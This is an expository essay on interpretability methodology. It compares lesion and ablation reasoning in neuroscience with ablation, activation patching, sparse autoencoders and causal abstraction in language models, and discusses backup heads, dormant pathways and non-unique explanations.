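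*Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, argues that a pattern of activations represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences the model's behaviour in a way that fits the task, and can misrepresent it. The paper prefers intervention to probing because probes provide evidence only of the first condition, while interventions can provide evidence of the second.

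On one account, one thing directly causes another if changing the first while holding everything else fixed changes the second. Holding everything else fixed is difficult in practice because the rest of a brain or network often reacts to the loss of a part. Even if nothing else reacts, the researcher still has to work out what the part was doing.

### Patients with opposite problems

Neuropsychologists have long inferred the functions of brain areas from what patients can no longer do after damage. A patient who can do one task but not another shows a single dissociation. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, use the example of a damaged knee to explain why this is weak evidence of function. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but struggle to run, because running demands more of the same joint.

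A double dissociation requires a second patient with the opposite problem. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria gives an example from reading. Patient KT could read every regular word and every made-up word but only 47% of irregular words (such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "tint"). Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has one module for whole words and another for spelling rules.

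Some double dissociations have a simpler explanation. Suppose two patients get these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A (mild damage) | 80% | 60% |
| Patient B (severe damage) | 20% | 40% |

Patient A may do better on Task 1 than on Task 2, and patient B the reverse, even though A outperforms B on both. The patients may have different amounts of damage to a single system, with mild damage impairing Task 2 and more severe damage causing performance on Task 1 to collapse. The pattern is more convincing evidence of separate systems if each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks, as KT and WB do.

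Patients CAV and PW also meet that condition. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% and 67%. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut reported a similar double dissociation in a neural network that had no module for either kind of word.

According to Bullinaria, the network learned to convert the spellings of 40 words into meaning features and then into pronunciations. An extra group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and helped the network settle on the exact meaning. The network lost mostly abstract words when Plaut cut connections from the spelling units, and mostly concrete words when he cut connections to the clean-up units.

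*Commentary on Thomas* explains why. The concrete words had more meaning features, so they benefited more from the clean-up connections and depended less on the connections from spelling. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, although standard lesion reasoning would imply separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

Bullinaria replies that the two sets of connections did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the only disagreement is over whether to call them modules. This is partly right, because the double dissociation did reveal a division of labour in the network. But it would be a mistake to name the two parts after the words they affected most.

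However, Malharin and colleagues point out that in Plaut's network, random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit. They tested whether this was also true of a simpler network, which linked spelling directly to meaning and also connected the meaning units to each other. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and cut between 10% and 80% of the connections at random to simulate 100 patients.

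When they cut connections between spelling and meaning, most of the patients did worse on abstract words. But at every level of damage, some did worse on concrete words. Two patients with opposite problems could therefore have damage to the same set of connections. (Cutting connections among the meaning units only ever produced the concrete deficit.)

These simulated patients counted as opposites even if the differences between their scores were small. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations can be the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the difference between two scores varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 patients will do at least 20 points better on the first task, and about 23 on the second. If researchers mainly publish striking cases, readers will see those 46 patients and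 few of the others.

Bullinaria warns that small networks exaggerate this problem, because losing a single unit can greatly change the output. In his simulations of regular and irregular items, the apparent double dissociations disappeared as he added units. He suggests using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly needs.

Interpretability researchers are less likely to be misled by chance because they can repeat an ablation over thousands of prompts and compare it with many random ones. Yin and Steinhardt's results on in-context learning form a double dissociation of this better-tested kind. Ablating function vector heads harmed few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads did more harm to the token-loss difference. This is good evidence that the two groups of heads contribute differently, but Plaut's network is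 a reason not to conclude that either group is a module for the measure it affects most.

### Testing every transistor in a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied lesion reasoning to a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game system. The simulation tracks the state of all 3,510 transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's "behaviours".

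"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

By ordinary lesion reasoning, some of the 186 transistors would be "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an adder, that are not specific to any game. A transistor might matter for only one game because only that game used a certain instruction before its first frame.

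Recording the transistors' activity was no more helpful. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed, which in a neuron would suggest a role in vision. But Jonas and Kording present five of these transistors, and none was directly involved in setting the brightness. They think the apparent link to brightness probably came from differences between stages of the game.

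Jonas and Kording see little reason to think the methods would work better on a brain than on a chip, though they accept many of the differences that could be raised against the comparison and agree that these call for caution. A small team designed the chip, which has one type of transistor and always does the same thing in the same state. Neurons are noisier and more varied, and typically have far more inputs than a transistor.

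Trained networks also differ from the chip in where they store task-specific information, which further weakens the comparison. The 6502 can run any program, and everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's code, so the chip could not have contained a Donkey Kong transistor. A language model's weights contain everything it has learned, so it could have components that serve only one kind of task. Han and colleagues found neurons that mattered much more within one domain than in others, which suggests that some models do have such components.

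A table of lesion results could look the same whether or not specialised parts exist. A head that matters for only one of the three tasks tested may also matter for a fourth, untested task. Jonas and Kording say their lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers can come close to this by writing pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, although they may still be wrong about which operations the model uses to process those prompts.

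### Sudden silencing and permanent damage

The effect of losing a brain area also depends on when researchers measure it. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments on zebra finches, whose learned song depends on an area called HVC, which receives input from another area, Nif. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds started singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

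In five other birds, they injected Nif with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young finches. Injections slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the change did not come from the drug leaking into HVC.

Rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water showed the same pattern. Temporarily silencing a small part of the motor cortex severely disrupted this skill, but rats with much larger permanent lesions performed normally when tested five to ten days later. In one rat that had both procedures, only the silencing impaired performance.

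To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's activity dropped immediately and some of the first songs were badly degraded. HVC's spontaneous activity recovered over the following hours, and by the second day the song was back to normal. The rats recovered without practising the task, so relearning does not explain their results.

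The researchers suggest that HVC neurons adjusted to the loss of input until they were active enough to produce the song again. A simulation with this kind of adjustment behaved similarly, but other mechanisms are possible. On this account, silencing Nif disrupted the song because it disturbed HVC, not because Nif supplied any part of the song.

Otchy and colleagues call a part "instructive" if it supplies information or computation essential to a behaviour, and "permissive" if the behaviour only needs the part to be active at the time. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song, though they think it is instructive when young birds learn to imitate others.

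Permanent lesions don't always give the right answer either. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, says that any manipulation may show only one piece of the picture. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some inhibitory neurons in a circuit that finches need for singing. The birds' songs were severely disturbed for about two months and then recovered. A researcher who listened to the birds only after they recovered might have concluded that those neurons played no role in song.

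An ablated language model has no such recovery period. Its weights stay the same unless someone trains it further, so its later layers never adjust to receiving input unlike any in their training. In this respect, ablation is more like injecting muscimol than like a lesion that has had time to heal.

However, researchers can partly separate the two roles in a network by comparing two kinds of ablation. If setting a head's output to zero ruins a behaviour but replacing that output with its average does not, the head is probably permissive for that behaviour.

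### Two heads that can each supply the answer

Silencing Nif made it look more important than it was. Ablation in language models can also make a component look less important than it is, when other components compensate for its loss. Suppose a model has two attention heads, A and B, that can each supply the answer to a question. The table compares this model with one that needs both heads.

| What the researcher does | Either head is enough | The model needs both heads |
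|---|---|---|
| Removes A | Answer survives | Answer lost |
| Removes B | Answer survives | Answer lost |
| Removes both | Answer lost | Answer lost |
| Disrupts both, then restores A | Answer returns | Answer still lost |

In the first model, someone who removed one head at a time would find no effect from either and might decide that both were irrelevant. If losing the answer counts as damage of 1, removing A or B alone does damage of 0 and removing both does damage of 1, so the whole effect comes from the interaction between them.

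Removing and restoring a head also give opposite results in each model. Each head is sufficient but not necessary in the first model, and necessary but not sufficient by itself in the second. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend testing both necessity and sufficiency, because papers often treat evidence that a component can change the output as evidence that the component is necessary.

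Even all four tests together do not show whether A and B in the first model both supply the answer every time, or B supplies it only when A is missing. The results in the table would be the same either way. To find out, a researcher has to record what B does while A is intact.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. If three heads can each supply the answer, removing any two of them will still have no effect.

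Brains have similar arrangements. *Methods matter* describes two areas in monkeys, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent loss of either area impairs these movements only temporarily, but loss of both causes a lasting impairment.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. They were surprised that this happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same kind of compensation when single attention heads are ablated, across models of different sizes and families, though the repair was imperfect.

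In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the name mover heads that help GPT-2 small supply a missing name. In their test, the gap between the logits for the right and wrong names was 2.57. Removing the three name movers changed it by only 0.28, but removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

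They then tried to find the backups automatically. For each remaining head, they measured how much ablating it changed the output with the name movers present and again with the name movers removed, then ranked the heads by the increase. A real backup outranked a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other groups of three heads, causing similar damage, the ranking found the backups no better than guessing. So the backups responded specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

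This method needs only two ablations per head, but the researcher must already know which heads to remove first. If A and B were perfect substitutes, removing either one alone would not show the researcher where to start. The name movers were easier to find because they write the name directly to the output.

### Do backup heads switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many "backup" components are active all along, rather than only after another part fails, and that they normally suppress the answer. When the answer's main source is removed, they stop suppressing it, which looks like a repair.

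Their main experiments had four language models judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activity by degrees and measured how much other components supported the right verdict. They describe the result with the equation

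E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is a component's contribution to the right verdict, and λ is the strength of the core's signal. The core's activity is normal at λ = 1, halfway between its values for the two statements at λ = 0, and at its value for the partner statement at λ = −1. "Own" is the component's contribution when the core favours neither answer, and the slope γ measures how the contribution changes with the core's signal.

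A component with own = 1 and γ = −3 would contribute −2 in the intact model, opposing the right verdict, and 1 once the core's signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, although an ablation would make it look as if it had switched on to help. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B behaved much like this, with its contribution rising from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

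Ahmad and colleagues found that the components' contributions changed roughly linearly with the core's signal. A true backup's contribution should instead stay flat until the signal becomes weak enough, then rise. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 changed reliably with its signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction. Lines fitted to three levels of λ predicted the contributions at two other levels with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well, and the relationship levelled off when they pushed the signal beyond λ = −1.

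They also tested GPT-2 small on the missing-name task. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the equation, all with negative slopes. If this account is right, "backup name mover" describes what such a head does in a damaged model and is a poor guide to what it does in an intact one. Gong and colleagues' ranking does not depend on which account is right, since it uses only how much a head's effect grows.

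Setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average both count as ablating it, but they correspond to different values of λ in the same equation, and those values also vary from prompt to prompt. Two studies that ablate the same neuron may therefore weaken its signal by different amounts, which makes their results hard to compare.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If interventions can locate a piece of knowledge in a model, that should help someone who wants to change it. Kevin Meng and colleagues tried this in 2022 with a form of activation patching called causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it has three steps:

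1. Run the model normally and record its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris".
3. Repeat the noisy run with the original activations restored in one place, and see how far the probability of "Paris" recovers.

Restoring the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had a large effect, and Meng and colleagues could change a model's answer by editing weights there. This seemed to confirm that the middle layers store such facts.

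In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether editing works best in the layer with the strongest tracing result, as it should if tracing shows where a model stores a fact. They found that it did not, and that they could change facts by editing layers other than the ones tracing had identified. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results had some relation to success, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

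The tracing results may still be right. Tracing measures which activations can restore an answer, while an edit only has to make the model produce a different one. A later layer could override a fact that an earlier layer had retrieved. But the result undermines the argument that a fact must be stored wherever an edit succeeds. Edits can also be superficial, and Joshi and colleagues note that some fail when the question is reworded.

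### Opening a path that the model does not use

Patching can change a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a network with three neurons receives an input of +1 or −1 and should output the same number. Its output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
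| Input +1, after patching | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Only neuron 3 affects the output. Neuron 1 also carries the input, but no other part of the network uses it. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is always 0.

Now suppose a researcher patches a direction that weights neurons 1 and 2 equally. Patching copies the sum of the two neurons from the second row into the first, so the sum falls from 1 to −1 and each neuron falls by 1. Neuron 2 becomes −1, which it never does on a real input, and the output flips. The researcher might conclude that the network represents its input along this direction, although patching either neuron alone would not have changed the output.

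Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in 2023 and called the unused route a dormant pathway. They reported examples in the missing-name task and in the recall of facts. They also suggested that dormant pathways could explain Hase and colleagues' finding, since an edit might work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use to recall the fact.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also ruled out explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches.

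The three-neuron example shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is. Researchers can check for it in particular cases by splitting a patched direction into its parts and testing whether the patch produces activations that never occur on ordinary text. If it does, as with neuron 2, the change in output is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

### What a successful intervention supports

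Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusal, an association claim is that certain activations predict whether a model will refuse. An intervention claim is that changing those activations changes how often it refuses. A counterfactual claim is that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. Evidence for a claim at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next.

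In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as asserting more than the method supported. For example, papers often used patching results to describe "the" circuit for a behaviour, although another circuit might produce it too. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues accept that some authors may have been following the field's habits without meaning anything stronger.

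They regard counterfactual claims as very hard to verify. This seems too pessimistic for claims about removing a component. A researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt without a given attention head and see what it outputs, whereas nobody can return a patient to the same moment with the damaged region intact.

Joshi and colleagues insist that researchers who remove a part must say what else stays fixed. Suppose head B is inactive unless head A is missing. Removing A then changes nothing if B can respond, but destroys the answer if the researcher freezes B at its normal output. Similarly, when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 small and froze the heads that their ranking had picked out, the gap between the two names shrank sharply. This test shows how much the intact model's answer depended on the name movers, while removing them without freezing other heads shows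 how well the model performs without them.

Counterfactual claims about concepts are harder to establish. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, a researcher might steer the model along a "harmfulness" direction. But that direction may also carry other concepts, such as illegality or an angry tone. If the model then refuses, the researcher has found a way to control refusal but does not know whether recognising harm caused it.

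Interventions remove one of the main doubts about probes and features, which is that the model may not use the information they identify. Careful interventions can also show that a component helps cause a behaviour, at least on the prompts tested. But interventions are much less useful for inferring a model's state from its activity. Suppose that amplifying a feature reliably makes a model lie. This shows that the feature can cause lying, but not how often the feature is active when the model is honest. We still don't know the feature's Bayes factor as a sign of lying, or the base rate of lies.

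Interventions also leave open what operation a component performs. This matters because a model can need a part for a capability that the part does not implement. To find out what a part does, researchers need to test changes for which rival accounts predict different results. Wang and colleagues did this by altering the position of a repeated name separately from the name itself.

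## Can the system's own structure supply the right categories?

Wang and colleagues could test rival accounts of what a head did because their task was precise. But even a careful experiment can mislead if the name of a capability covers things that a system does in different ways. Many neuroscientists and philosophers hope to correct such names by studying mechanisms. This approach merges two capacities if the same mechanism produces both and splits a capacity if different mechanisms produce it.

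Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, shows the appeal of taking categories from a system's own structure. He seemed to answer arithmetic questions, but he was responding to small, unconscious head movements by the person asking, and people who know this wouldn't class what he did with human arithmetic. Francken and colleagues use him as an example of two performances that look alike but have different explanations.

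They also give an example from vision. The brain uses expectations to interpret noisy images, and there are two accounts of how it does this. In one, higher areas suppress the expected part of the signal, so that only the surprising part travels onward. In the other, higher areas sharpen the expected part, so that it becomes stronger than the alternatives. If brains did both, this approach would split one capacity into two.

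Francken and colleagues accept that science often makes progress this way. But they object that mechanisms cannot provide a neutral standard, because deciding what counts as one mechanism already requires a view about the capacities.

### When are two mechanisms the same?

No two mechanisms match atom for atom, even in the same person at different moments. Calling two mechanisms the same always means ignoring some differences, and the abstraction problem is deciding how much detail to ignore.

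Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron. Francken and colleagues say that the spins of neighbouring electrons line up in all three, but for different reasons. Lightning may have magnetised the lodestone, a manufacturer pressed the ceramic magnet from heated powder in a magnetic field, and a current in a coil of wire aligns the spins in the electromagnet. We can correctly count one mechanism if we describe only the aligned spins, or three if we include how they came to be aligned.

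In both accounts of vision, the brain uses expectations to filter out noise, and the accounts differ only in the finer detail. The mover heads in GPT-2 medium likewise have one function if we describe them as raising the logit of whatever they attend to, but two if we describe them as copying names and copying colours.

We can choose a level of detail once we know what we want to explain. The three magnets are alike if we only want to pick up nails, but a crane that can drop its load needs the electromagnet. The difficulty is that we were supposed to use mechanisms to work out which capacities there are to explain, and we now have to pick a capacity before we can compare the mechanisms.

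### Where does a mechanism end?

The boundary problem is how to decide which parts belong to a mechanism and which are only background conditions. An electromagnet attracts nothing without power, so the power source could count as part of the magnet. A magnet's pull also changes with temperature, but few people would count the surrounding air as a component. In the vision example, the images that lose out to the expected one could be part of the selection mechanism or just what it selects from. Francken and colleagues think either answer is defensible.

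In practice, neuroscientists use contrasts and lesions to draw the line. This works only relative to the chosen task and control, which brings back the operationalization problem of whether the task measures the capacity at all. The reasoning therefore runs in a circle:

1. To find out whether two tasks measure the same capacity, researchers compare the mechanisms behind them.
2. To compare the mechanisms, they decide which details and which parts matter.
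3. To decide that, they rely on a view of what the capacity is and which tasks measure it.

### Going round the circle more than once

Francken and colleagues don't think the circle is vicious, because researchers need not return to the original task. In the vision example, the two accounts came from experiments with line drawings and illusory contours. A later experiment by Kok and colleagues used a new task, with striped patterns and sounds that taught people which pattern to expect. The results favoured sharpening, which settled for now the question the earlier experiments had raised about which mechanism to look for.

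The study of temperature developed in the same way. Scientists began with the feeling of hotness, without knowing what, if anything, it detected, and then improved their instruments, measurements and theories of heat in turn. Francken and colleagues expect researchers to similarly adjust how they define tasks, capacities and mechanisms until the three fit together. They admit that a field might settle on a scheme that fits together well but is much worse than one nobody has considered.

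That risk is a reason to look for disagreement among the three as well as fit. Kok's experiment was useful because the two accounts predicted different results. If researchers choose only tasks that count as good under their current categories, everything may fit because no task could have revealed a conflict.

### Starting again from the brain

Some researchers would rather discard the old categories than adjust them. Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, note that today's categories still broadly match a list that William James used in 1890, including attention, memory, imagination and reasoning. They contrast incremental approaches, which revise such a list, with radical ones, which replace it with new categories, usually starting from brain regions.

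Incremental approaches may keep the faults of the old list. Researchers who take a radical approach have to justify the basis for their new categories and show that these are categories of cognition, not just mathematical patterns. An algorithm can sort thousands of brain maps into six groups or sixty. We learn little about the mind from a group until someone works out what the people in those experiments were doing, usually by going back to the names of the tasks.

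A more general difficulty is what some philosophers call the triviality problem. We pick out a mechanism partly by what it produces, so almost anything a person can do has a mechanism. For example, the mechanism for remembering a shopping list while standing on one leg is whatever in the brain and body makes that possible. If having a mechanism were enough to belong in the cognitive ontology, remembering a list while standing on one leg would count as a capacity.

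Mechanisms therefore can't provide a useful list of capacities by themselves, but they are evidence about which list is useful. If two abilities depend on the same mechanism, then practice, injury or drugs that affect one will probably affect the other. Grouping them supports more predictions than grouping abilities that merely look alike.

Krickel and Goddu propose borrowing a standard from biology. Biologists count a bat's wing and a human arm as the same trait because they share a structure and an ancestry, even though they do different jobs. A dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin are different traits, although they do the same job. On the account Krickel and Goddu adopt, a trait's identity depends on a developmental mechanism that the trait cannot form without and that has no backup. When researchers switch off one gene in insects, a forewing grows where the hindwing should be, so that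 gene helps determine which trait develops and not just its size or colour.

They suggest classifying cognitive capacities by developmental mechanisms of this kind, which would involve both the brain and the organism's interactions with its environment. Whether two capacities count as the same would then depend on these mechanisms rather than on a scientist's choice of task. But they offer this as a proof of concept, and scientists would still start with existing capacities and decide which to merge or split. They would also have to identify the developmental mechanisms, which raises the same abstraction and boundary problems.

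### Are features the basic units of a network?

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar hope for neural networks. If the features they learn were the network's own basic units, researchers could start from those features instead of from human categories.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and also used two existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

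Researchers tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, adding it should make the reconstructed activations more accurate. If it duplicates information already there, that information is counted twice and accuracy should fall. Many features improved accuracy. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the dictionary of 768 had nothing similar. On text where that feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

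A bigger dictionary may merge features as well as add missing ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine can have a feature for every combination, so it needs only one. Training favours using fewer features at a time, so the larger dictionary learns the nine combinations, even though colours and shapes are the simpler units.

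Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder rewrote each direction as a sum of about four "meta-features". A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

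This is good evidence that many features share parts. It is weaker evidence that the features are nothing more than those parts, because the meta-features accounted for only 55% of the variation in the feature directions. The remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. The breakdown also doesn't show that GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining those parts, because it only describes how directions relate to one another.

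Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary's size to suit the task. This is another example of the abstraction problem. "Einstein" and "famous German scientist" may both accurately describe the same activations, and the right description depends on what we want to explain.

### Do the same features come back?

A dictionary could also depend on chance. Training starts from random values, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that changing only those values can produce substantially different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for each feature in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order.

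They compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. The labels of unstable features mostly described surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. So for someone who studies the features with the largest effects, instability is less of a problem than the overall figures suggest.

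Longer training reduced the share of unstable features only to about 8%. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but with a similar number of active features it captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the newer type.

Unstable features can also reflect real structure in the activations. Suppose one run represents part of the activations with three orthogonal directions, and another run uses a direction midway between them. Its cosine similarity to each of the three is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it counts as a new feature. But it lies in the same three-dimensional space, and the two runs may have recovered exactly the same space with different axes.

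Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space covered by the unstable features in one run closely approximated the space covered by those in another. They also built artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features shared a two-dimensional space. Autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80, but a feature from the shared space reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This makes subspaces better candidates than single features for properties of the network rather than of the training run. But subspaces are much less informative. By the study's measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 spanned around 60% of the available dimensions, so many possibilities remain even when there is agreement about that region. The artificial example also doesn't show that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

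The researchers also ran a control on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features nearly disappeared, but automatic labels for the remaining features could still score well. They call this the dead-salmon control, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that a feature would reappear in another run, or even that the network has learned anything.

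### Matching an algorithm to a network

Other researchers begin with a hypothesis about the algorithm and ask whether the network's structure matches it. Causal abstraction makes that question exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simpler algorithm and i is a change to the network. The map ω turns that change into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. The equation holds if we get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and run the algorithm with it.

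They illustrate it with a small network that takes two pairs of numbers and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal numbers or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether the numbers in each pair are equal, then whether the two results agree. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). These values are the same only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so together the neurons can represent whether the first pair matches.

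To test this, a researcher can copy those two neurons' values from one input to another:

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Are the pairs alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, 1, 0, 1 | Equal | Unequal | No |
| B: 0, 1, 0, 0 | Unequal | Equal | No |
| A, with the two neurons copied from B | Unequal | Unequal | Yes |

The algorithm predicts a "yes" that neither original input gives, and the network's output changes to match. This is activation patching with a definite prediction of the result. Researchers repeat it over many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree.

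In larger networks, the information may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often train an alignment map, which re-expresses the activations along new axes, and then swap values along some of those axes. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

### Many explanations of one small network

Agreement under intervention is a demanding test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one explanation would pass it, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

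There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

The researchers first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the neurons in each circuit, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. One neuron can fit two gates because its gate depends on which values count as "true". For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and "and" if the cut-off is between 1 and 2.

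Next they worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

Some of these totals exaggerate the disagreement. The circuit search counts two circuits separately even if one just has a spare connection, and a part that can compute XOR alone may not be what the whole network relies on. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss because the algorithms describe different intermediate steps. Both already had perfect scores, so more tests of the same kind would probably not separate them.

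Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks trained on logic gates are very different from language models. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of possible explanations, up to about four gates, so a model that has to do many things might have fewer rival explanations. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

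One reply is that we don't need a single explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities and make the same predictions. If an explanation lets an engineer predict and control a model, it may not matter that another would work equally well. This reply is reasonable for an engineer, but less so for someone who claims that a component implements a particular step, since the rival explanation may have no such step.

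Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for researchers who want a single explanation, such as requiring it to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different one for having one more node.

### Any algorithm for any network

Even a strict criterion fails if the map between network and algorithm is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

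1. The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, some set of activations would produce any given output.
4. The network is large enough for its neurons to be matched, in order, to the algorithm's steps.
5. The network already solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. Because the activations still contain the whole input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's next step. Because every output can be produced by some set of activations, the map can then select activations that give the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore does the computation, and the network only has to pass the result along. Neuroscientists warn of the same mistake in decoding from the retina, where a powerful classifier takes the place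 of the map.

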